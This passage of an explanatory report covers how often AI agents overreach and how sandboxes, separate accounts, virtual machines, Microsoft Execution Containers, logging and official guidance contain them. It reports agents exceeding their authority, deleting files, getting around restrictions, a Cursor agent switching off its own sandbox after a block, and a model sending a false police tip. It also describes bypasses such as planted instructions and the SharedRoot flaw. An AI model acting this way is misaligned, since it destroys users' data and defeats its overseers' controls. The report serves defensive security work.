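All the actions involved websites and other outside systems, so the account is evidence that current models overreach, but not that they delete users' files. It also describes only selected examples and does not report how many tasks went without a problem, so it cannot be used to estimate how often models overreach.

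### How often does it happen?

Qu and colleagues measured how often agents overreach in about 7,500 trials on 500 harmless tasks, each with at least one trap, such as a file that looked disposable. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something outside its authority or read a sensitive location such as the SSH key folder. The table shows the share of overeager runs for the three models tested in every client.

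| Client | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Each figure comes from 500 runs, except the OpenHands figures, which exclude runs that timed out. Sonnet 4.6 overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to stop and ask before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more of its tasks than the others, about 75 percent against 70 to 74 percent, although excluding the timeouts may inflate its rate. The software around the model apparently matters more than the choice among these models.

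The percentages measure how often the agents overreached, not how often they lost files, and reading a private key counts as much as deleting one. The clients also ran with their permission gates disabled. A person who rechecked 50 runs disagreed with about a quarter of the overreach verdicts, and all of those disagreements were in one category of scenario.

The researchers also tested whether stating in the prompt what the agent may do reduces overreach. In 76 paired tasks, Claude Code running on Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 3.9 percent of runs with such a statement and 15.8 percent without it. For GLM-4.6, the rates were zero and 17.1 percent. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and other details, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A written limit is worth including, but the larger effect came from a small set of tasks that suited it.

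Other tests give higher figures because their tasks are harder. *SNARE* (2026), which generates scenarios to provoke overreach, found it in 19.51 percent of 10,000 runs. Playtech reports that *Coding Agents Are Guessing* gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 2,208 deliberately vague requests about running servers and software, and that between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs broke at least one limit.

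Anthropic has tested destructive actions more directly. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model behaved destructively in 18 to 25 percent of trials in Claude Code settings, compared with 40 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6. In these trials, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output and the model continued it. The figures are useful for comparing models, but they are weak evidence of how often a model behaves destructively in an ordinary session.

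The same summary reports that, in monitoring, Mythos Preview got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions. A completion is one reply from the model, and a task can take hundreds. If the rate were exactly 0.01 percent and each reply were an independent chance, about 1 percent of 100-reply tasks would include such an event. The true rate is lower by an unknown amount, and it measures how often the model got around restrictions, not how often it destroyed files.

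Test results also differ from behaviour in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that adjust their behaviour to what they infer a test is measuring heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It also reports that models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in use. The tests therefore predict how models rank in use better than how often they heed warnings.

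The cases show that the harm is possible and sometimes severe, but not how common it is. No maker has published the share of ordinary tasks that end in lost files, or the share of users who have lost files.

### What backups and undo features can recover

Neither the Trash nor ordinary iCloud synchronisation protected Davidov's photographs. The agent had deleted them by command, which bypassed the Trash, and iCloud had already copied the new arrangement of folders. He could recover them from the separate store of removed files only because he looked within 30 days.

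That deadline matters when a loss goes unnoticed. Anthropic found the false police tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, even though the company was studying the model's behaviour. A family might not open an old photograph folder for a year. Overwriting is harder to notice than deletion because the file is still there and its name looks right.

Git protects against a bad edit as long as its history survives. By default, that history is in a folder inside the project, where the same clean-up can delete it, as happened to the developer with the junctions. PocketOS similarly lost its backup because it was on the same storage volume as the database. A copy on another machine avoids that, but an agent with the user's login for that machine may be able to change the copy too.

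Snapshots record the state of a disk at a given moment, so they can quickly reverse a mass deletion, including one made by command. They cannot recover work done since the last snapshot, and snapshots stored on the same disk are lost if it fails. An agent with administrator rights can usually delete them. An undo feature inside the client is more limited, because it can restore only changes that the client recorded, and a script may delete thousands of files without the client recording any of them.

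A backup that the agent's account cannot alter would have limited the loss in each of these deletions to the work done since the last copy. The backup also has to be recent. Guillemot rebuilt most of his data from scattered records, but he could have restored it from a daily copy. A backup cannot undo a form that the agent has submitted to a website, so the user has to ask the recipient to reverse the submission.

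## How well do approval prompts and sandboxes contain the agent?

The protections below act between the model's tool call and its effect on the computer, whereas a backup helps after a loss. These protections differ mainly in what enforces them.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale for how strongly a limit is enforced, from a taxonomy of agent sandboxes published in March 2026. A limit scores 0 if nothing enforces it and 1 if the restricted program can ignore or bypass it. It scores 2 if the program can't bypass it from inside but an operator could change it, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is structural. A sentence asking the agent to stay in one folder scores 1 at best. The table lists the usual protections in rough order of strength.

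| Protection | What enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the model's instructions | The model | Hostile text overrides them, or the model misreads them |
| Approval prompts | The client, then the user's judgment | The user approves something harmful |
| Review by a second model | The client, following the second model's verdict | The verdict is wrong |
| Process sandbox | The operating system's kernel | The permissions are too wide, or a tool runs outside |
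| Separate user account | The operating system's file permissions | The agent misuses folders shared with it |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, which runs the simulated computer | The virtual machine has access to the real disk |
| Execution on the provider's servers | Physical separation | The provider holds the files and logins the task needs |

The order holds only for comparable settings. A careful process sandbox can protect more than a careless virtual machine.

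### Rules, prompts and reviewers

Many agents include security rules in the text the model receives at the start of a session. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) points out that only the model applies these rules, so text that arrives later can override them. In the overreach experiments, a written statement of what the agent was allowed to do still lowered the rate of unauthorised actions, but it did not bring every model's rate to zero.

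An approval prompt is stronger because the client's code holds the tool call until the user answers, so the model cannot skip the question. But the user's answer may not prevent harm. Nick Davidov had approved a reasonable request and still lost the family photographs. Prompts also take time. If a task involved 200 tool calls and the user spent five seconds on each, approving them all would take almost 17 minutes. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), many people avoid this by running agents with no human review of each action, which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls "YOLO mode".

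A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts because it limits the harm a command can do. Codex's usual settings let it edit project files without asking about each change. Claude Code still asks before running sandboxed commands unless the user chooses "auto-allow" mode, which can run them without approval. The sandbox's settings matter more in that mode because nobody reviews the commands first.

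Some clients ask a second model instead of the user. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI blocked the action whenever they failed to answer, which is the right default, but a reviewer can also answer wrongly. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare this with the protections inside a processor. One of them marks areas of memory from which no program may run, and it works every time. A guard that correctly refuses 99 percent of forbidden actions leaves an attacker the other 1 percent. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

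1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 14 percent for 15 attempts and 63 percent for 100. Real attempts aren't independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better, and one who repeats a hopeless trick will do worse. Christodorescu and colleagues think that provable defences resting on a probabilistic component may be impossible.

Runtime Guard, which sells a competing product, similarly says that Anthropic's reviewing classifier is an improvement over no controls but "not a deterministic enforcement boundary". Its own product uses fixed rules that allow a command, block it or require confirmation. These rules apply to commands sent through Runtime Guard's own tools, and the company acknowledges that an agent could bypass them by not using MCP. Fixed rules therefore still need a mechanism that forces every action through them.

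### What a process sandbox restricts

The operating system can enforce these limits. When the client starts a command, it has the kernel restrict the new process, and every program that the command starts inherits the restrictions. Checks that clients write into individual tools do not carry over in this way. On macOS, Seatbelt checks a process's requests against a list of rules. On Linux, Bubblewrap gives the process its own view of the computer, which can leave out files outside the chosen folders. On Windows, AppContainer runs the process under a restricted identity that can open only what it has been granted access to.

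Two widely used clients set similar limits. The table is based on OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

| What a command can do | Codex, standard workspace settings | Claude Code, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Write files | In the workspace, except folders such as .git and .codex | In the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user adds, except protected locations |
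| Read files | Most of what the user's account can read | Most of the machine, including SSH keys and cloud credentials |
| Use the network | No | Only through a local proxy that checks each address against an allowed list, which starts empty |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. It isn't available on native Windows, where commands run unrestricted, so Windows users have to run Claude Code inside the Linux subsystem to use it.

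With these settings, an instruction planted in an invoice could not make a command upload the folder directly to an attacker, but commands could still read the user's private keys. OpenAI allows this because compilers and other development tools need files scattered across the disk, and a narrower limit would break a lot of ordinary work. OpenAI relies on the network block to stop commands from sending out the files they read.

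That block covers only commands. When a command prints a key, the client, which runs outside the sandbox, sends the output to the provider with the next request. The model can then pass the key to any other tool it is allowed to call. In Claude Code, the list of allowed addresses does not limit the tool that fetches web pages, and MCP servers run with the user's full access. The built-in Read tool also follows its own permission rules, so a user who wants to protect a folder has to block both commands and the Read tool from reading it.

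A sandboxed agent can also cause harm later by changing files that then run outside the sandbox. OpenAI gives the example of a code formatter installed inside a project, where the agent has permission to change it. If the user's editor runs that formatter on every save, the altered code would run with the user's full rights. Git often ignores the folder that holds such packages, so the change might not appear in a list of modified files. Codex keeps the project's Git folder read-only partly because an agent could similarly alter hooks, the small scripts that Git runs automatically.

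Some clients let the agent ask to leave the sandbox. After a command fails inside it, Claude can request permission to run the command again unrestricted. This brings back the approval prompt when the user is most likely to want the task finished. A strict mode turns these retries off. Nothing similar stopped the Cursor agent that switched off its own sandbox after a command was blocked.

A sandbox can also fail to start. GitLab runs its agents on machines for automated jobs and uses the same open-source sandbox package as Claude Code. If a job lacks the rights the sandbox needs, the agent runs without it, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, administrators have been able to make such jobs fail instead. The same package can also give different protection in different products. GitLab's sandbox blocks reads of the SSH key folder, while Claude Code's allows them by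 default.

### A separate account

Account permissions do little to protect users from their own programs, but they become useful when the agent has a separate account. The agent can then open its own files and whatever the user shares, but it has no more access to the user's documents and browser profile than a colleague signed in to the same computer would have. Microsoft considers this separation a security boundary.

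Windows can also give the second account its own session, with a separate desktop, clipboard and input devices. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), this reduces the risk that another program fakes what the agent sees on the screen or sends it false clicks. Windows can attribute everything done in the session to the agent's identity, which would help investigators, who now find the agent's actions mixed with the user's.

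Running an agent in a fresh account is less convenient because the account has none of the user's logins, settings or installed tools, and somebody has to share the invoice folder with it. The agent can still damage every invoice in that folder if it has write access, and it can read the user's mail if the user signs it in to webmail.

### Virtual machines and the SharedRoot flaw

Programs in a process sandbox or a second account share a kernel with the rest of the computer, so a serious kernel flaw could let them out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that took over that kernel would still have to get through the hypervisor. Microsoft cited research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes when it announced plans for micro-VMs, which are small virtual machines meant to start quickly and use little memory.

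Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, has built three prototypes that run a coding agent's commands outside the user's environment. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) describes how every command from Claude Code, Codex or the coding agent Pi runs in a separate Linux system that can access only the folders and internet addresses the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in a closed compartment, one uses Apple's containers, and one uses QEMU, a program that simulates a whole computer. All three accept commands in the same way, so a user can switch between them without changing the agent.

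Codex's local sandbox restricts commands in the user's existing environment. OpenAI decided against using a container because many developers have customized their laptops over years, and reproducing that setup takes work. Some of their tools also have to run on the real machine.

Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine, but at the time of its SharedRoot flaw in July 2026, the computer's whole disk was attached to that machine with write access. One flaw inside the virtual machine was therefore enough to expose everything on the disk. Cowork asks the user to approve folders one at a time, but this limits the damage only if the other folders stay out of reach when something inside the virtual machine fails. If the app had attached only the approved folder, an attacker would also have had to defeat the hypervisor to reach the rest of the disk. Attaching the original files read-only, with a separate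 place for new copies, would also have protected them from deletion.

The virtual machine does nothing for Cowork's screen control, which runs directly on the Mac.

### Execution on somebody else's computer

Running the agent's actions on a remote computer keeps the agent away from the user's disk. Windows 365 for Agents gives a company's agent a cloud PC separate from the employee's machine. Microsoft says that if an attacker takes over the agent, the damage stays in a cloud PC that the company can discard. OpenAI's dots work similarly when they browse.

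Running the agent in the cloud does not protect the data the task itself needs. Someone has to upload the files the agent works on, such as invoices, and any email it sends is still real. A provider that runs the whole agent on its own servers needs no client with the user's rights, so it no longer has a way to run commands on the user's computer, but the user has to trust it with any files and passwords the agent uses.

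### Microsoft Execution Containers

Windows now offers several of these barriers through one system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). In November 2025, Microsoft described agent user accounts whose actions administrators could follow in the ordinary Windows event logs (Microsoft, 2025). Its agent workspace, which gave an agent its own account and session, was then in private preview. In June 2026, Microsoft announced an early preview of MXC, a more general system that offers a separate session as one of several options. MXC became generally available on 7 October.

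Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC), starts from the principle that "an agent cannot be its own security authority". In its example, an agent updating a website needs to change the site's files and may need to read the live server's configuration, but it should not be able to edit that configuration, even if that is the quickest way to finish. With MXC, a developer or administrator lists the permitted files and network addresses in a settings file that the agent cannot change. MXC translates the list into whatever mechanism the chosen container uses. The table combines the descriptions in Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* and IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*.

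| Container | What separates the agent | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Process | AppContainer on Windows, Seatbelt on macOS, Bubblewrap on Linux | Quick jobs, such as running code the model has just written |
| Session (Windows only) | A separate account, desktop and clipboard | Long tasks and work in ordinary applications |
| WSL | A Linux environment on Windows | Development with Linux tools |
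| MicroVM (experimental) | Hardware virtualisation | The riskiest operations |

Process containers need the Windows 11 builds that Microsoft released in late August 2026 or newer ones, and session containers need later builds still.

MXC has three modes, because an allowlist that is too short stops the agent from working. Enforcement mode blocks anything not on the list. Learning mode does the same and records each refusal in a report. Permissive mode allows and records actions that are not on the list, so a developer can find out what an agent needs before restricting it. Windows' other protections still apply in permissive mode. The reports are available only for process containers on Windows.

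At launch MXC supported OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Unsloth AI and OpenShell, Nvidia's system for controlling agents. Microsoft expects Claude Code, Manus, Perplexity and Raycast to follow. GitHub's version covers the commands and tools that Copilot starts, including local MCP servers that support it. Organisations can make GitHub's version compulsory with settings that their developers cannot weaken, according to GitHub (2026).

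Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft left for later both the identity controls that would distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's, through its Entra and Agent 365 products, and the policies for managing containers through Intune, its tool for administering company computers. Millward's *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (2026) reports that the Intune policies are due "soon".

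The missing Intune policies matter for the trust problem discussed earlier. Windows does not put every agent into a container. The client's maker has to adopt MXC and choose how much to contain, from only the code the model writes to the entire agent, so a dishonest maker could leave its own program outside. Intune would let a company's administrators impose restrictions on process containers regardless of the developer's choices, but only if the agent uses MXC.

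### Treating the model as untrusted

All the stronger protections assume that the model may issue any request. Pirch and colleagues argue for this assumption by comparing an agent with an operating system, as Li and colleagues did. In their version, the model is the untrusted user, tools are the requests it may make, and the agent's runtime, the software that handles those requests, must do the kernel's job. Under this view, training the model to behave well is useful, but nothing important may depend on it.

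In May 2026, researchers examined four open-source agents to see whether their runtimes contained them. They sorted OpenClaw-style agents into four groups and took the most popular from each: OpenClaw for broad features, IronClaw for security, Nanobot for a small code base, and Nvidia's NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. Several of the protections failed in practice, even against attackers with modest abilities.

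All four agents had the same two faults. They fed trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, which is like letting two programs write to the same memory. They also checked file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages, so a fault in that code could undermine the check. Even the agent designed for security had both faults, which suggests that they come from a common architecture rather than careless programming in one project.

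The study chose its agents by popularity and left out coding agents such as Claude Code, on the grounds that their makers control the environment more tightly. Its results therefore don't apply directly to coding agents, but the experiments on three terminal agents also found that checks inside the client were easy to bypass. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could reduce many of the vulnerabilities, but that some agent behaviors would remain insecure by design. They also found that running these agents safely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge, which most home users don't have.

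### Who writes the rules?

A kernel can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow the wrong thing if the rule is badly chosen. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no equivalent, because it starts with only a request in everyday language, and the program that carries out the request does not exist until the model starts working.

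In one example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, where programmers track their work. The ideal rule would let the agent open that page and write in the comment box, and nothing else. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, and the rule has to change. By then the agent has read a page that strangers can write on, so if the model proposes the new rule, the strangers may have influenced it. Clearing the agent's memory first would be safe, but the agent would lose its work so far.

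The invoice task has the same difficulty. A rule that lets commands read and rename forty files but blocks network access would fit the original request closely. If the user then asks the agent to look up a supplier's full name and email the list to an accountant, the agent also needs the web and the mail account. Few people would stop to write a new policy, and it is easier to allow everything from the beginning.

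Containment depends partly on what the rules cover. A rule about clicks is useless for an agent that works through the screen, since the same click can open a menu or make a payment. ceLLMate, a research system for browser agents, applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to a website, where a payment is recognisable however the agent made it. Two other designs, CaMeL and FIDES, have the model write its plan as a program first, so that software can check where data would flow before anything runs. They need tools with clearly defined functions, such as "send email", and would have more trouble with a general shell.

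Another approach is to derive the rules from a record of what the agent does, which MXC's permissive mode can supply. The record includes any mistaken or planted actions taken during the recording, though, so a developer who copies it into the rules without reading it could permanently allow them. TClone avoids this risk by recording a person instead of the agent.

AWS's Strands Box, a free sandbox in preview for Apple-silicon Macs, has rules that can depend on the agent's earlier actions. Seatbelt confines the agent, whose shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic must pass through four checkpoints that share one history. The rule engine blocks any action it checks unless a rule allows it. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests once the agent has read a customer-data folder, whichever tool it used to read it. Other rules can cap a payment service at 100 dollars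 a day or let the agent publish code only after the tests pass. The agent also holds placeholders instead of configured API keys, and the network checkpoint inserts the real keys into outgoing requests, so printing the environment variables doesn't reveal those keys.

Rules of this kind are easier to write in advance than a complete list of permissions because nobody has to predict the task. They can still block legitimate work. A ban on web requests after reading customer data would stop a theft but also prevent the agent from sending a customer the right invoice.

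Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, acknowledges that the rules can look hard to read and write, but says the best coding models already write them well. It is reasonable to have a model draft the rules before it has read any outside text, provided that a person checks the draft. Brooker also concedes that the checkpoints add a lot of code that has to be correct, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the rules. Files that the user grants to the agent directly don't go through the checkpoints. The kernel still confines the agent to those files, but the history doesn't include its reads of them, so reading a customer folder granted this way would not trigger a rule about customer data.

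## How should a person or an organisation set such a service up?

Anyone who installs an agent chooses, often without noticing, which account it runs in, which machine it runs on and where the model runs. These choices matter more than most settings inside the client, because they limit the damage when the model follows a planted instruction or a bug bypasses the client's checks. For most people with private files on their computer, the best compromise is a separate machine or virtual machine that holds only copies of the files a task needs. The worst choice is the user's own administrator account, which many people have by default.

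### Five set-ups compared

The table shows the most that each source of harm could reach through the computer. "Account" means every file, saved login and program that the user's account can open. "Machine" adds the operating system and other people's files. The table assumes the client has not installed a helper program with system rights, which would let a hijacked update control the whole machine even under a standard account.

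| Set-up | Hostile text | Flaws in the client | Hijacked login, server or update | The provider | The model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own administrator account | Machine, after a click or a bypass | Machine, after a click or a bypass | Machine, after a click or a bypass | Machine, after a click or a bypass | Machine, if the user clicks |
| Standard account | Account | Account | Account | Account | Account |
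| Standard account with a process sandbox and a list of allowed addresses | Project folder, plus reading elsewhere | Account | Project folder by tool call, account by update | Project folder by tool call, account by update | Project folder |
| Separate machine or virtual machine with copied files | Copies and any logins kept there | Copies and any logins kept there | Copies and any logins kept there | Copies and any logins kept there | Copies and any logins kept there |
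| Local model under a standard account | Account | Account | Account, by update | Nothing | Account |

If the service runs under an administrator account, all five sources of harm can reach the user's files and logins from the start. An attacker gets the rest of the machine if the user clicks Yes on a permission prompt or a command silently bypasses the prompt. A model that is working as intended is unlikely to bypass the prompt, so its mistakes reach the rest of the machine only if the user clicks Yes. People keep this setup because it doesn't make the computer any less convenient to use.

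A standard account replaces that click with a password that an office worker usually doesn't have. It protects the operating system and the computer's other users, but the owner's documents are as exposed as before, so the whole row is marked "Account". The inconvenience is small, mainly needing an administrator's credentials to install some software. Windows users who want to stay administrators can turn on Administrator Protection. Microsoft announced its general availability on 17 November 2026, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*.

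A process sandbox helps most against mistakes, because a bad command can damage only the project folder. It protects less against hostile text, because commands can usually still read most of the disk and may be able to send data out through an allowed address, as they did through Anthropic's own upload service in the attack on Claude Cowork. MCP servers often run outside the sandbox and expose the rest of the account. The client also runs outside it, so an attacker who exploits the client or replaces it through an update gains access to the whole account. Confining the provider requires a sandbox around the entire client, supplied by somebody else. A task that needs another folder or website fails until the user adds it to the allowed list, and many users will eventually allow too much.

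On a separate machine, the agent that renames the forty invoices has forty copies and nothing else of value. Hostile text, a client flaw, a hijacked update and the provider can all reach the same small collection. A mistake destroys copies, although an email sent from that machine is as final as any other. The protection depends on some details:

- The whole client has to run inside the virtual machine, and the real disk must not be attached to it, as it was in Cowork's SharedRoot flaw.
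- The copies should not be in a synchronised cloud folder, or a deletion will spread to the originals.
- A copy of a software project should leave out Git's history unless the agent needs it, since that history may contain old passwords.
- The agent should have its own login to the AI service. Otherwise an attacker who plants instructions in the user's preferences reaches both machines.

A second computer on the same home network can usually also contact the other devices there, so its internet access needs limits too.

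This set-up takes the most effort, because somebody has to copy files across, check the results and bring them back. The agent also can't use the programs already open on the user's desktop or the browser where the user is logged in, which is much of the appeal of an agent that works through the screen. The set-up suits jobs with clear inputs and outputs, such as renaming files, converting files or coding, far better than managing a mailbox.

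With a local model, no AI company receives the files or can send a tool call, but the other risks remain. The client still has the user's rights and its own bugs, its maker still controls updates and may collect telemetry, and instructions planted in an invoice still reach the model. The user also loses some speed and quality, which could mean more mistakes. The resistance rates that providers publish for their cloud models don't show how well a small local model would resist planted instructions. Combining a local model with a separate machine addresses more of the risks in the table than any single option, but has the drawbacks of both.

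Every set-up that uses a cloud model gives the provider whatever data the task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that even when a company runs the software on its own devices, prompts, retrieved material and tool results may still go to the model's provider. Using a separate machine only limits what else the provider can get. If Grok Build had run on a machine that held only a copy of one project, it could have uploaded that project but not the owner's home folder. The supplier names and bank details in the invoices would have reached the provider under any arrangement except the local model.

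### What official guidance recommends

On 19 February 2026 Microsoft's Defender research team published *Running OpenClaw safely*, which describes the assistant as "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation" because it combines reading text from strangers, downloading and running add-on code, and acting with stored credentials. The researchers suggest that the right decision for most organisations may be not to use it.

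Anyone who uses such a service should give it a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, accounts created only for the agent, and no sensitive data. Microsoft also recommends limiting which internet addresses the machine can contact, checking the agent's saved instructions for rules nobody remembers adding, and reinstalling regularly even if nothing seems wrong. A backup of OpenClaw's workspace folder preserves the agent's working state without its credentials, but a backup of the whole settings folder includes them, so restoring it after a break-in could also restore stolen credentials.

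Malwarebytes' *OpenClaw* gives ordinary readers similar advice but says it may feel overly technical, because using such an agent safely is still experimental. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* offers an easier test, which is whether the agent has the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three breaks the usual route for stealing data. Running the agent on a separate machine with harmless copies removes the private data, and a strict list of allowed addresses limits communication, but a standard user account removes none of the three.

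The reasons Microsoft gives in its February warning, which names only OpenClaw, apply to any agent that reads outside text and runs commands with the user's credentials, although coding agents from large providers have more built-in controls. Microsoft has since added OpenClaw support to its execution containers, which may make OpenClaw safer on Windows. But most of those containers share a kernel with the rest of the computer, unlike a separate machine.

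On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that organisations should build in security controls from the start and expand their use of agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks.

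Taken literally, this guidance rules out running an agent in an employee's ordinary account on a computer that holds confidential files, because the account itself gives broad access. It would also rule out the invoice task, which involves bank details. Few companies that have adopted coding agents are likely to follow it that strictly.

OpenAI's guide for corporate security chiefs, published in August 2026, is more permissive, which is unsurprising because OpenAI sells agents. OpenAI accepts higher-risk work if something other than the agent controls the serious steps. It tells security teams to ask what each agent's "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most consequential thing the agent can finish before another independent decision. In the guide's example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew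 it. The supplier and the amount are both within its payment limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. OpenAI wants the renewal to require separate approval.

The same test applies to home users. An agent that can only draft emails has a smaller maximum effect than one that can also send them, even if both can read the whole mailbox. However, the guide notes that an agent that has read sensitive records could still leak them by another permitted route when a person must approve each message it sends. The guide lists eight kinds of attack and failure to test for, from prompt injection to tampering with logs, but does not include misuse by the provider itself.

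### Administrator rights and their removal

A company can impose many of these choices on its staff. The oldest method is to take away permanent administrator rights. Privilege-management products such as Delinea's can then restore those rights for particular programs or for a limited time. A rule in such a product can make an agent run without administrator rights even when its user has them, or stop it from starting a shell. On Windows, Delinea's product can also prevent an elevated agent from creating a new local account, which an intruder could use to return.

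Delinea acknowledges that its file blocking doesn't stop programs that run on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, and some agents are Node.js programs. The blocking intercepts the standard Windows functions for opening files, but Node.js programs use lower-level calls that bypass it. The company advises customers to block such an agent from starting, or to rely on Windows' own file permissions, which the kernel applies to every program. Windows may show these agents only as a process called node.exe, so a rule to recognise them also has to match the command line and the installation folder.

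Delinea's product does not inspect prompts, replies or traffic to the model, so an administrator cannot use it to find out what an agent has uploaded. Developers commonly run agents in code editors, WSL and Docker, but the product cannot identify which extension is running inside an editor or apply rules to individual programs inside WSL or Docker.

Microsoft is working on finer limits than an account allows. JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026) reports that in October the company announced "dynamic permissions", which give an agent only the privileges it needs for one task, for a fixed time, instead of all of its user's access.

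### Finding and blocking agents

A company can't restrict agents it doesn't know about, and an agent running under an employee's account looks like any other program. According to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026), its Defender security software has been able to list more than 50 kinds of agent and MCP server on Windows and Mac computers since 29 October, with the device and user account for each. These include Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw and Ollama Desktop, an app for running models locally.

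Discovery requires Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 licence and works only on enrolled computers, so an employee's own laptop at home is normally not covered. In the preview version, the inventory listed each combination of user, device and kind of agent only once, so Claude Code in 15 project folders appeared as a single entry. A security team would not learn from that entry which customer's project the agent was working on.

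On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) announced a way to act on such findings through Intune, its device-management tool. An administrator lists forbidden agents, Intune marks any Windows device running one as noncompliant, and the organisation's sign-in rules then block that device from corporate resources until the user removes the agent. *Microsoft Ignite 2026*, a review by the independent Intune specialist Burgerhout (2026), compares this with the checks companies already make for disk encryption and operating-system versions, and warns that almost everything in the announcement is still in preview.

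This control blocks the device from company data but does not stop the agent, which can still read whatever is already on the disk. Microsoft's example policy identifies forbidden programs by their MSI product code, an identifier from one Windows installer format. Developers often install terminal agents through package managers such as npm, and those installations have no MSI code. A company that relied on this policy alone could therefore detect the desktop app but miss the command-line version.

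Microsoft is also adding Intune policies for execution containers, which it launched in October without them. Administrators can use these policies to limit approved agents' file and network access, but only for agents that support the containers.

Defender can also scan the user's prompt, each tool call before the client runs it, and each result that comes back, and it can block an action when it detects prompt injection. Microsoft describes these as quick checks at fixed points, not continuous monitoring. They mostly use hooks, which are connection points the client provides, but Defender inspects network traffic for some agents that have no hooks. As of late October this protection was still in preview, ran only on Windows and varied by agent. Microsoft recommends starting in a mode that records detections without blocking them, to see how often they are wrong. Because the scans look for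 planted instructions, they would probably miss a deletion the agent made by its own mistake.

### Keeping records the agent cannot change

If an agent can rewrite its own transcripts, they are not reliable evidence of what it did, so a company needs records on another system. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a coming preview of such records in Purview, its data-protection product, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* (2026). The planned features include audit logs of agent activity and risk detection for coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Codex and OpenClaw. Microsoft Defender also sends its alerts to the company's security team.

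According to OpenAI's guide, such logs should record at least who started the task, which agent carried it out, what context and policy applied, each tool action and its destination, any approvals or refusals, and what changed. They should leave out sensitive content where possible, because a log full of customer data is another target for attackers.

These logs are also one of the few ways to notice a tool call unrelated to the task, whether it came from a hijacked server or from the provider. This works only if the logs are recorded independently of the client. A hostile client could bypass its own hooks, but it would be harder for it to hide a new process from the operating system or an upload from the company's firewall.

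How long a company keeps the records also matters. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) previews 90 days of built-in storage for Defender data. That would barely have covered the time Anthropic took to discover its model's false tip to the police.

When a log reveals a problem, the person responding has to both stop the agent and cancel its tokens. OpenAI warns that ending a task may leave valid tokens with other services, and that cancelling a token does not stop work already under way. A home user should likewise close the client, check that its processes have ended, and then change the passwords and keys the agent could read.
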